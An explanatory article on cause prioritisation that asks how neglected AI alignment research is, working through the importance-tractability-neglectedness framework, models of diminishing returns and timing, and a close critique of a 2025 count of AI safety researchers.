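# How neglected is AI alignment research, and what is one more researcher worth?

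## What neglectedness means and why people count researchers

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. Examples include training a language model to admit what it does not know and looking for ways to catch a model that behaves well only when observed. People who are thinking of joining the field, or of funding others to join it, need to judge whether one more researcher would matter. A common argument that one more would matter is based on neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem now receives. According to this argument, a newcomer should add more to alignment than to a large field such as cancer research, because few people work on alignment.

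Technical AI safety is a wider field that includes alignment, along with interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can and will do), robustness (keeping a model reliable when its inputs are strange or hostile) and AI security (stopping attackers from stealing models or tampering with them). Most counts of people cover this wider field, because staff pages, grant records and job boards rarely separate alignment work from the rest. A researcher may study a model's internals to find hidden goals or just to fix a bug, and the same study can serve both purposes. A count of "AI safety researchers" therefore probably overstates the number who work on alignment itself.

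### Where the argument came from

The argument comes from philanthropy. In 2012 GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, complained that most foundations pick their causes "from the heart" and only start asking hard questions when they pick grantees. GiveWell wanted to choose causes systematically, so it looked for a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, a reason why markets, voters or local charity would not close that gap, and a shortage of other strong philanthropists. But it also counted existing funders in an area's favor if they kept getting excellent results, which it took as a sign of room for more.

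The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *ITN framework* credits Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, with the first version of the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, around 2013. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, from May 2014, he judged policy causes by their importance, tractability (the prospects of winning) and "crowdedness", his word for the opposite of neglectedness. The GiveWell team behind this work later became Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving.

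Owen Cotton-Barratt put the framework into mathematical form in late 2014, and in 2016 the careers charity 80,000 Hours published a version for people choosing what to work on. Those readers are deciding where to spend one career, whereas Karnofsky was deciding where a foundation should spend money and staff time over several years.

### The arithmetic

What a person choosing a problem wants to know is the good done per extra unit of effort, where the unit can be a dollar or a year of somebody's work. That is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits it into three factors:

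$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more effort}} \times \frac{\text{\% more effort}}{\text{extra person}}$$

The first fraction is importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale. The second is tractability, or solvability, and the third is neglectedness. The percentages cancel, leaving the quantity on the left side of the equation.

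Suppose 1,000 people work on a hypothetical problem, solving it would be worth a million years of healthy life, and doubling the workforce would solve a tenth of it. One newcomer adds 0.1% to the workforce. If the thousand newcomers needed to double the field all contribute equally, each solves 0.01% of the problem, which is worth 100 years of healthy life. If the field had 10,000 people instead, and the value of solving the problem and the effect of doubling the workforce stayed the same, one newcomer would add 0.01% to the workforce and contribute 10 years of healthy life.

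People count researchers because the third factor, neglectedness, is one divided by the size of the field, so a head count is enough to calculate it. The other two factors need judgement. Solvability is the hardest to score, as 80,000 Hours admits, because scoring it means anticipating the future. 80,000 Hours once scored it qualitatively, then switched to estimating what share of a problem would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it, perhaps 10 to 100% where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where it is slow. Even within that range, a wrong guess about solvability can throw the answer off by a factor of a hundred. An argument based on the head count relies on the best-measured factor, which may not be the one that affects the answer most.

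The example also implicitly assumed logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. It did this by keeping solvability fixed while the field grew tenfold.

A head count needs less precision than the arguments over it suggest. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, adds the scores, and treats a difference of three points or fewer between two problems as a close call. Having 2,000 people in a field instead of 500 changes its score by about 1.2 points, while personal fit, which 80,000 Hours scores separately for each reader, can change the total by four.

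The framework works only when importance and neglectedness are measured for the same problem, and a mismatch does more damage than a miscount. For example, someone might take the importance of preventing every kind of AI catastrophe but count only the people with "alignment" in their job titles. They would overestimate the value of one more researcher, because their count leaves out other people working to prevent those catastrophes.

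The other is to forget indirect effort, the work of people who help with a problem while aiming at something else. Few institutes study the causes of ageing directly, yet most progress on ageing probably comes from the rest of biomedical research. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and corrects for indirect effort under solvability, since doubling the number of specialists will achieve less on a problem that outsiders are already helping to solve. This is consistent as long as the correction is made, but a low head count quoted by itself doesn't include it.

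### The next person and the average person

The framework estimates marginal value, which is what one more researcher or dollar adds. This can differ greatly from average value, which is a field's total achievement divided by the number of people in it. As 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* points out, doctors in rich countries do a lot of good on average, but an extra doctor struggles to make a big contribution because those countries already have plenty.

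Vaccination shows the same gap in money. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that in the 2000s, vaccinating more children in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about every $300 spent, in today's money. Organisations such as Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. Vaccines are no less effective than they were, but a donor who judged them by their average record would overestimate what the next dollar could buy.

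The same caution applies to alignment. A famous result from a small team in the field's early years is evidence of what the average researcher, or the first few, contributed, but it is weak evidence of what somebody who joins now would add. A decade of slow progress also doesn't prove that the next person will achieve nothing.

If two problems are equally important and respond to effort in the same way, extra effort does more good on the less crowded one. A crowded problem can still be the better choice if it is more important or responds better to effort. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* draws on a decade of experience with this tradeoff. The funder still finds that the first dollars into a truly neglected field go especially far, but it now gives importance significantly more weight than it used to and will enter a crowded area that is important enough.

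### Crowded problems with ignored solutions

Linda Linsefors and Amber Dawn Ace (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, argue that because effort rarely spreads evenly across a problem, people should ask how much effort a particular solution receives, as well as how much the problem does. Their example is nuclear war. The world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and the nuclear winter that could follow, but only a small fraction as much on preparing to feed people if prevention fails, for instance by researching foods that grow without sunlight. A donor who ruled out nuclear war as "not neglected" would never consider the food research.

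Global neglectedness is how little effort the whole problem receives worldwide. Local neglectedness is how little effort one approach, role or institution within it receives, regardless of the total. Both terms are descriptive, so calling an approach locally neglected means that few people pursue it and doesn't imply that more people should.

That reservation is needed because there is a good reply to Linsefors and Ace. A biotechnologist who commented on their post was interviewing at a start-up that built sensors from an unusual kind of molecule. The company had almost no competition as a maker of those sensors, but a great deal as a seller of laboratory tests. An approach may be ignored within a busy field because people who know the field have looked at it and chosen something better. In that case, the lack of people working on it is a warning, or at least something to explain before joining.

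It is also easy to be wrong about which approaches are neglected. Linsefors and Ace gave rainforest protection as a second example, describing it as an effective answer to climate change that only a few organisations pursue. Another commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as such natural solutions. Karnofsky had anticipated this difficulty in 2014, when he wrote that a policy area can be full of academic research but have hardly any think-tank work. He expected to find out whether ideas that look neglected from outside really are only by investigating them more deeply.

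Institutions can be locally neglected too. The LessWrong essay *Have we already lost* (2026) says that the AI company Anthropic probably employed more AI safety talent, weighted by skill, than any other organization in 2024. Its share was then less than half of the total, but by 2026 it was a clear majority. This is one observer's impression, and there is no agreed way to weight people by skill. But if it is roughly right, universities and government institutes could have a shrinking share of the talent even as the field grows.

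Local neglectedness is also harder to use in career planning, because approaches come and go faster than problems do. Someone who spends five years training for AI safety can still find work to do in the field afterward, but a gap in one narrow method may have closed by then. Local neglectedness is therefore a better guide to choosing next year's project than to choosing a degree.

### Three benchmarks

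"Neglected" also needs a standard of comparison, and people use at least three without always saying which.

The simplest measure of neglectedness is absolute size. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 for neglectedness, one with 1,000 (the right order of magnitude for technical AI safety) scores 6, and one with 10,000 scores 4. The scale also scores annual spending, from 8 at $10 million to 4 at $1 billion. If the two scores differ, the lower one counts because it reflects where most of the resources are. A field with 1,000 full-time staff and $1 billion a year therefore scores 4.

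A second way to judge neglectedness is to compare a field with similar ones. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets roughly 100 times as much research money, over $80 billion a year against $800 million, by Coefficient Giving's figures. Tuberculosis therefore gets about a twelfth as much per death. Still, $800 million is a lot of money, enough for a neglectedness score of barely more than 4. So tuberculosis research is neglected relative to cancer research but not in absolute terms. Lead poisoning was neglected by both measures. It causes over 1.5 million deaths a year but received only $10–15 million in annual philanthropy before 2024, about a hundredth of what malaria or tuberculosis received.

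The third benchmark is the size a field ought to be. This is closest to the everyday meaning of "neglected", since a neglected child gets less care than they should, but it is also the hardest benchmark to apply. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health by 80,000 Hours' figures, and only a tiny number of institutes work on its causes, so it looks neglected by either of the other benchmarks. But many scientists stay away because they think the problem is very hard. If they are right, the field may be about as large as it should be.

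80,000 Hours says neglect is a good sign only when other people are ignoring the problem for bad reasons, such as not caring about those it harms. Its favourite example is future generations, who have no votes and no money. The condition is harder to apply to alignment because the market encourages some of the work. A model that doesn't follow its users' instructions sells badly, so companies have reason to work on that unprompted. It is much less clear whether they have the same reason to care how a model behaves when nobody is checking.

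The third benchmark can also make the argument circular. If "neglected" means "smaller than it ought to be", then calling alignment neglected already assumes that the field should grow, so it can't be a reason for more people to join. An argument from neglectedness has to start with one of the first two benchmarks and then show that the field is smaller than it ought to be.

Arguments about when AI safety would stop being neglected tend to go wrong because people use different standards. Some people mean something like the world's effort against climate change, where governments spend hundreds of billions of dollars and many of the engineers who help have never thought of their jobs as altruism. By that standard, AI safety has hardly begun. Others mean only that the field is no longer so empty that everyone should drop what they are doing and join it, whatever their talents. Quite a small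 field could meet that standard.

A middle standard compares AI safety with the next-best problem. Suppose that pandemic prevention received a fixed $1 billion a year, and that someone judged AI safety ten times as important and equally solvable. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would do more in AI safety until that field reached $10 billion a year. Someone who judged it a hundred times as important would put that threshold at $100 billion. These two people could agree on every head count and budget and still disagree about whether AI safety is neglected, because they disagree about how important it is.

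### The answers in dispute

People who know the field disagree about how neglected alignment is. Some think it is still badly understaffed given the stakes. Others think it now has plenty of money and junior people but too few senior people to direct them. Some think researcher counts understate the field's size, because a good deal of useful work is done under other names. And some grant that AI safety as a whole has become crowded but think almost no one works on its core problem, which is aligning AI far more capable than its makers.

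## The theory of diminishing returns and where it fails

Dividing by the size of a field gives the right answer only if progress follows a logarithm. Let $R$ be the effort that has gone into a problem, in researcher-years, and suppose that progress is

$$P(R) = k \ln R$$

where $k$ is a constant for that problem. Each doubling of $R$ adds the same amount, $k \ln 2$. The slope of the curve is the value of one more unit of effort:

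$$\frac{dP}{dR} = \frac{k}{R}$$

Each newcomer to a field twice as large therefore contributes half as much. In the earlier example, doubling a workforce of 1,000 solved a tenth of the problem. The first newcomer would solve 0.0144% of the whole problem and the thousandth 0.0072%, and the 0.01% figure is the average across all 1,000 newcomers.

None of this proves that returns are logarithmic. As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, keeping solvability fixed as the work proceeds already assumes logarithmic returns. Support for that assumption therefore has to come from elsewhere.

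### Not knowing how hard the problem is

Cotton-Barratt offered a reason to expect diminishing returns in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He treats a problem as having a difficulty $D$, the amount of effort at which somebody solves it completely, with no progress before that. For problems such as fusion power or machine superintelligence, people don't know $D$ even to within a factor of ten. Someone that unsure should spread their belief fairly evenly across orders of magnitude, so that $D$ is as likely to lie between 10,000 and 20,000 researcher-years as between 100,000 and 200,000. Under this log-uniform distribution, every doubling of effort has the same chance of success.

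Suppose that $D$ is log-uniform up to some limit $b$, and that the field has spent $R$ without solving the problem. Every value of $D$ below $R$ is now ruled out. What remains stretches from $R$ to $b$, and the chance that the next unit of effort solves the problem is about

$$\frac{1}{R \,\ln(b/R)}$$

Suppose $R$ = 5,000 and $b$ = 1,000,000 researcher-years. The logarithm of 200 is about 5.3, so the next researcher-year has a chance of about 4 in 100,000, and the next 5,000 together have a chance of about 13%. Both inputs are invented, but the result is not very sensitive to the upper limit. Raising $b$ to ten million lowers the next researcher-year's chance only to 2.6 in 100,000. Doubling $R$ instead lowers it to 2.2 in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the problem has a solution, so any doubt about that lowers these chances.

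$R$ is all the effort so far, whereas a head count covers only the people working now. Cotton-Barratt shows that the two stay in proportion as long as a field grows at a steady rate. A field of 1,000 people that had grown by a quarter every year would have about 5,000 researcher-years behind it, while one that had employed 1,000 people throughout its fifty years would have 50,000. The formula therefore gives the next person in the older field a much smaller chance.

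### Fields made of many problems

Alignment may be a collection of problems with no single solution. Cotton-Barratt also considered this case, imagining a field whose problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude. If people solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in difficulty yields roughly as many solved problems as the last but takes about ten times as much work. Progress is again logarithmic, but here the logarithm describes the field's actual progress, whereas before it described only expected progress.

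The argument also assumes that hard problems are not systematically more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Alignment could violate both assumptions. If the hardest problem is controlling AI far more capable than its makers, and most of the value lies in solving it, then solving many easier problems would achieve little.

The order of work also matters. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and people work on all of them in parallel. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cuts the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would give a factor of 2. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. He doubts the gap matters much in practice, because it comes from running out of problems, and real fields tend to find new questions as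 they grow.

Cotton-Barratt collected some historical evidence for logarithmic returns in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015). The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources going into science grow exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. Approvals of new drugs in the United States look similar, although there are competing explanations for that. Cotton-Barratt also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young ones.

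If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, doubling the field cuts the value of the next person by 29%, rather than the 50% implied by dividing by the head count. Because alignment is a young field, dividing by the head count may exaggerate how much the value of an additional researcher has fallen as the field has grown. It may also exaggerate how valuable an additional researcher was when the field was tiny. But the number of first-rate contributors is too uncertain a proxy for progress to support much reliance on the exact exponent.

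### How much tractability can vary

Knowing $R$ would hardly help if $k$ varied by a factor of a million between problems, but Thomas Kwa argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that it usually varies far less. He starts with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of effort. A problem ten times as tractable would almost certainly be solved by the next doubling, and people rarely leave such easy problems unsolved. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks a thousandfold increase would give most solvable problems a better chance than that. Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar view from his own formula, in which the guess about difficulty is inside a logarithm and so can seldom change the answer by more than a factor of ten.

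Kwa makes exceptions for problems that are impossible and for problems that nobody knows how to attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming gave time travel, teleportation and antigravity as examples of the second kind. He said that solving any of them would guarantee a Nobel Prize, but that nobody at Bell Labs worked on them. If nobody currently knows how to attack the problem of aligning very capable AI, the hundredfold range doesn't apply to it. Kwa's argument also assumes logarithmic returns, so it can't be used as evidence for them.

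### Several agendas at once

A newcomer joins a particular research agenda, a line of research with its own question and methods, rather than the field at large. The model can be extended to agendas by giving each one a weight $w$, which combines how much progress on it would matter with how readily it responds to effort, and letting $R$ stand for the number of people working on it. If the agendas contribute separately, total progress is the sum of $w \ln R$ over all of them, and one more person on an agenda adds $w/R$. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) used a formula of the same shape to compare work on AI that arrives soon with work on AI that arrives later.

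Suppose one agenda has a weight of 0.6 and 300 people, and another has a weight of 0.1 and 10 people. One more person adds 0.6/300 = 0.002 on the large agenda and 0.1/10 = 0.01 on the small one, so the next person does five times as much good on the small agenda. The best division of these 310 people would be in proportion to the weights, with about 266 on the large agenda and 44 on the small one. The model therefore doesn't imply that people should abandon popular work, and the advantage of joining the small agenda shrinks as more people join it.

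The weights are guesses, though, and the result depends on them. If the small agenda's weight should be 0.02, its advantage disappears. It also disappears if another 40 people already do the same work, perhaps in university departments that don't call it "alignment", because 0.1/50 is 0.002.

The formula fails for an agenda with no staff, because it gives the first researcher infinite value. If capable people have already tried the agenda and given up, its true weight may be close to zero. Asking them why they left is a better use of time than refining the calculation.

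The model also assumes that agendas are independent. A training method may be of little use without a test that detects when it has failed, so progress on the test can make the method more valuable. Estimating the value of each separately and adding the two leaves out this gain.

Researchers also aren't interchangeable. *Against neglectedness*, an essay written in response to 80,000 Hours' framework, argues that a few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, so a person and a cause should be assessed together. 80,000 Hours allows for a hundredfold difference in personal fit, which could easily outweigh a fivefold advantage for the small agenda.

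### Work with a known amount left to do

Some work has almost no diminishing returns. Clearing a huge pile of rubbish costs about the same per tonne throughout, at least until the site gets too crowded, so another worker is worth the same whether ten people are already at work or a hundred. Cotton-Barratt leaves such tasks out of his theory, giving the distribution of bednets against malaria as an example. Parts of AI safety may resemble them. If a test is well established and somebody has to run it on every new model, the number of untested models is a better guide to the value of another tester than the number of testers is.

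*Against neglectedness* raises a more troublesome case, problems that yield almost no benefit until they are completely solved. Eliminating an infectious disease is one example, and getting AI right could be another if any deviation from a perfect design would be disastrous. Such a problem may need a fixed amount of work, with the hard parts as necessary as the easy ones. In that case, each researcher-year contributes equally to solving it, however many came before.

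The objection is correct when people know roughly how much work the job needs, but it is much weaker when they don't, because Cotton-Barratt's single problem also yields no benefit until the work on it reaches $D$. His logarithm comes entirely from uncertainty about how large $D$ is.

Knowing more about a problem can show that returns to work on it aren't logarithmic. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so the problem was completely neglected. Yet increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because the world needed billions of doses. Increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made an appreciable difference. Similarly, someone who is confident that alignment needs at least 100,000 researcher-years, and that the field will fall far short of that before anyone needs the solution, shouldn't expect much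 from one more researcher and should look for ways to bring in a great many.

### When the next person is worth more than the last

The first people to work on a problem have nobody to learn from. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) describes finding several animal welfare issues that seemingly nobody worked on, such as the treatment of bait fish. He at first counted this purely in their favour, but came to see it as a disadvantage too, because someone has to build the knowledge from scratch, staff a new organisation entirely with beginners and persuade funders to care about a problem they have never heard of. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, writes that in most causes the first $10,000 probably goes into organising, setting priorities and trying projects that later turn out to be poor choices.

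Returns can also increase as a small organisation grows. A charity's only employee does the research, the accounts and the fundraising, while a fifth employee can specialise. Registering the charity takes about the same time whatever its size. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* concludes that a fifth employee can easily have more impact than the fourth.

Returns that rise and later fall trace an S-shaped curve. In a podcast interview that saulius quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill said that people who suddenly discovered AI as a problem, with no earlier investment or discussion to draw on, wouldn't know what to do about it. But he thought that the people working on AI risk had already done most of the initial work, which he took as a reason to continue. By that account, increasing returns are a poor objection to joining the field as a whole but a much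 better one to joining the 10-person agenda in the example, particularly for somebody who needs a mentor. An experienced researcher who could bring a team might conclude the opposite about the agenda, since a large enough group can get through the initial work at once. saulius regards the need for initial work as a minor consideration, which the value of learning whether a new cause is promising can outweigh.

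Money can also make people more productive. One reply to *Against neglectedness* suggests measuring effective effort as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. If funding quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same, each new researcher then adds twice as much effective effort. The commenter offers this as a case where an influx of money raises the value of an extra person. But if progress is the logarithm of effective effort, the gain cancels out:

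$$P = k \ln\left(F^{0.5}\, T^{0.5}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial P}{\partial T} = \frac{k}{2T}$$

Here $F$ is funding and $T$ is the number of researchers. Funding drops out of the answer because when more funding doubles the total, it also doubles each person's contribution to it. On these assumptions, if a field gains funding but no researchers, the value of adding one more researcher stays the same, while the value of adding one more dollar falls.

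### Other people notice gaps too

A shortage of people on an agenda is most informative when everybody else chose where to work at random. If they instead all shared the newcomer's goals, knew every agenda's weight and went wherever they would add the most, they would move from crowded agendas to emptier ones until $w/R$ was the same everywhere. The newcomer would then gain nothing by choosing a small agenda. If 300 people had settled on an agenda with a weight of 0.6, an agenda with 10 people would have a weight of 0.02. Agendas with nobody working on them would be worse than the rest.

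No real field is like that, because funders have different values and patchy information, and researchers have careers to think about. But some funders do look for neglected work, and the more competent they are, the less reason there is to think a remaining gap is worth filling. A gap is more promising when it exists for a reason unrelated to the work's value, such as results that take too long for a doctoral thesis.

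Other people also respond after the newcomer arrives. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that extra effort doesn't change how much everyone else does, and he expects this to be roughly true in the very short term. Later, early work might attract more funding by showing that an area is worthwhile. In the long run it might instead reduce funding, because the newcomer has used up some of the best opportunities. Displaced effort may still be valuable, depending on where it goes next.

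### Getting neglectedness to count twice

The same fact can be counted several times in the importance, neglectedness and tractability framework. Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, describes how a neglected cause can also score well on importance, because the problem remains serious when nobody has tackled it, and on tractability, because nobody has tried the most promising approaches. Most of the case for the cause then rests on its neglect. Wiblin recommends asking how important and tractable the cause and every alternative would be if nobody were working on them.

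The earlier mismatch between a broad problem's importance and a narrow head count causes a larger error when an analyst also relies on Kwa's hundredfold range. Suppose two problems are rated equal, and the analyst then widens the definition of one to include a neighbouring problem that is a thousand times as important, but that nobody works on or knows how to solve. Its importance rises a thousandfold while the head count stays the same. If the analyst believes that tractability varies by at most a factor of 100, they will lower their tractability estimate by no more than that. The widened problem now looks at least ten times better than the other, even though the next person would do the same work as before.

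This can happen without anyone intending to mislead. "Making sure that advanced AI goes well" is a natural description of what alignment researchers hope for, but it includes avoiding wars, coups and economic upheavals that no amount of alignment research would prevent. A safer method is to start from the work a newcomer would do, count everybody whose work substitutes for it, and credit that work only with the part of the larger problem it could solve.

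### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Economists have their own account of why extra researchers add less. A standard model of growth makes the rate of new ideas depend on the number of researchers now at work, $L$, and on the stock of ideas they have inherited, $A$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $\delta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace. If $\lambda$ is less than one, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only 41% more ideas per year. The exponent $\phi$ captures the effect of earlier discoveries, which can supply useful tools (positive $\phi$) or use up the easy finds (negative $\phi$).

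Duplication depends on how many people are working at the same time and how well they coordinate, so a hiring boom makes it worse immediately, while the depletion of easy ideas depends on everything the field has done so far and builds up slowly. You can't separate the two effects by counting researchers. Duplication also isn't always a loss in safety research, because a second team that repeats an experiment may find a mistake in the first team's work.

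Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends partly on the unit of measurement. Open Philanthropy gives the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. By the 2010s, each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity measured in doublings had fallen sharply. But each doubling also added far more transistors, and the number added per researcher per year had grown by a factor of tens of thousands. Alignment has no agreed unit of progress, which makes it hard to tell whether its research productivity is falling or rising.

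### Working now or later

The timing of a researcher's work can matter more than the size of the field. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argued that people see distant threats less clearly, so someone working on a specific AI risk decades ahead may pick the wrong risk or the wrong method, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. A survey he cited put even odds on roughly human-level AI by 2040.

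Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Correcting a field's direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, and a skill acquired early is useful for longer. An hour spent recruiting might yield a hundred hours of other people's labour. Ord guessed that work of this kind could be worth ten times as much now as later. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that it has stages that can't be done in parallel. That is a reason to start it early, but Ord didn't know how early. He advised putting more effort into direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and leaving more of the direct research for afterwards.

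Later events partly supported Ord's worry about nearsightedness, since anyone who chose a specific technical project in 2014 did so before the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was invented. But in a postscript, he credited Cotton-Barratt with an important reason to do direct work early. If AI arrives soon, the field will have had time for less research, so each piece will count for more.

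If returns are logarithmic and a problem has a deadline, $R$ should therefore count all the relevant work that people will complete before they need the solution, including work that nobody has started. One more researcher-year is worth ten times as much in a field that will reach 8,000 researcher-years by then as in one that will reach 80,000, even if both have the same head count today.

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt used estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare work aimed at AI arriving early (within twenty years) with work aimed at AI arriving late (in the fifty years after that). By the median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later problem would receive ten times as much total effort. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an extra year of direct work was worth about three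 times as much when aimed at early arrival. In a second model, where work attracts more work and the total keeps growing exponentially, work on the later problem was worth about 50% more. The estimates behind both results varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total effort, and Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's numbers for another's could flip the conclusion.

Ord's emphasis has since shifted. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could transform the world, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He expects AI safety to be more neglected now than it will be later, and calls this an extra multiplier on direct work done today. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work on scenarios where such AI arrives early is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

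Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so even a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. A five-year doctorate likewise loses about a fifth of its expected value because it may finish too late, and it loses more if many other researchers join the field in the meantime.

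## Counts of people working on AI safety

Every formula in the last section depends on the size of the field. The most commonly used estimate comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one. He estimated that in September 2025 about 600 FTEs worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

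Earlier estimates were smaller and often differed more from one another. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that the technical field had about 100 people, in roughly ten groups of ten, up from about 30 in 2017. The same year, 80,000 Hours estimated that 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500.

### How the 2025 count works

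McAleese looked for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He checked each one's staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at the number of FTEs. He also recorded when each organisation began, to plot the field's size for every year since 2010 and fit curves to it. By those curves, the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of technical FTEs by 21%. He puts non-technical growth at about 30% a year, although he found that a straight line, which has no constant percentage growth rate, fitted that data well.

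McAleese's growth rates are less reliable than his totals, because he gave each organisation its 2025 staff for every year of its existence. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people then, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. His curve also rises only when a new organisation opens, so it misses hiring at existing ones. For example, Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported in August 2024 that their teams working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year.

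The apparent doubling since 2022 has a similar problem. The rows for organisations that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, well above the 300 he counted at the time, partly because he has since found more organisations. Going from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of 26% a year, while going from 386 to 604 is 16%. The second rate is probably too low, since it assumes that none of the older organisations has grown since 2022. The field clearly grew, but we can't determine its annual growth rate to within ten percentage points from these data.

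For the same reason, they are a poor test of his earlier forecast. His 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He first reported an actual count of 620 and later corrected it to 604, so the forecast was about 20% too low. Some of that gap comes from the longer list of organisations, so the gap doesn't show that the field grew faster than he had expected.

### Inside the table

The correction from 620 to 604 came after a reader noticed that Apart Research, a group that runs research hackathons, appeared twice in the technical table, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese called this a mistake and replaced the two rows with a single row of 30. The revised table still shows a total of 645, but its rows add up to 629. Subtracting the 25 FTEs at three organisations that he marks as having closed their technical work in 2024 gives 604.

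Ten organisations account for 287 of the 604 people, or nearly half. The largest are the British government's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, METR (a non-profit that tests what AI models can do) with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. Another 38 groups have five people or fewer, and only 128 in total. The total count therefore depends much more on counting a few large teams correctly than on finding every small one. If Anthropic's team were actually twice the size listed, the count would rise by 40, about as many people as a dozen of the small groups have.

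Some rows also include people whose main job isn't research. The table counts 20 FTEs at MATS, a fellowship programme that trains new researchers, and 18 at Constellation, which runs a shared workspace and programmes for the field. These people may contribute a lot to AI safety, but they aren't competing for the same problems as a newcomer who wants to run experiments. The table also gives each organisation a single category, so it shows only roughly what people work on. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's staff count as interpretability researchers.

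### People missing from the list

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the total counts only people at AI safety organisations. He estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, while the table lists 10. He expected larger omissions among academics who work almost entirely on safety without using the label, and in China, where he knew of groups that use the label but weren't listed. The only Chinese group in the technical table is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 people.

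McAleese accepted the main point and said that he uses staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field. He gave the example of a researcher who splits the week between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods. His total excludes this researcher, even though FTEs are supposed to include part-time work. He had already suspected a similar problem in 2024, when Vaipan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what had become of the old figure of 400 people. McAleese answered that safety research in universities had probably grown faster than the new organisations.

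Overcounting is more common on the non-technical side. The table lists 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies AI from many angles. Someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned risks from very advanced AI, which would make the right number about six. He expected the same of other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess what fraction of each institute's staff to include and might have guessed too high.

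Another reader estimated the overall undercount from the revisions. The 2022 post gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and the 2025 post gave more than 100 for the same year. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, the true current total is probably 50 to 100% higher than the count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. But much of the 2016 revision came from the switch to constant staff numbers, which raises the count for every early year even if no new people are found. An undercount of that size is plausible, but the revisions are weak evidence for it.

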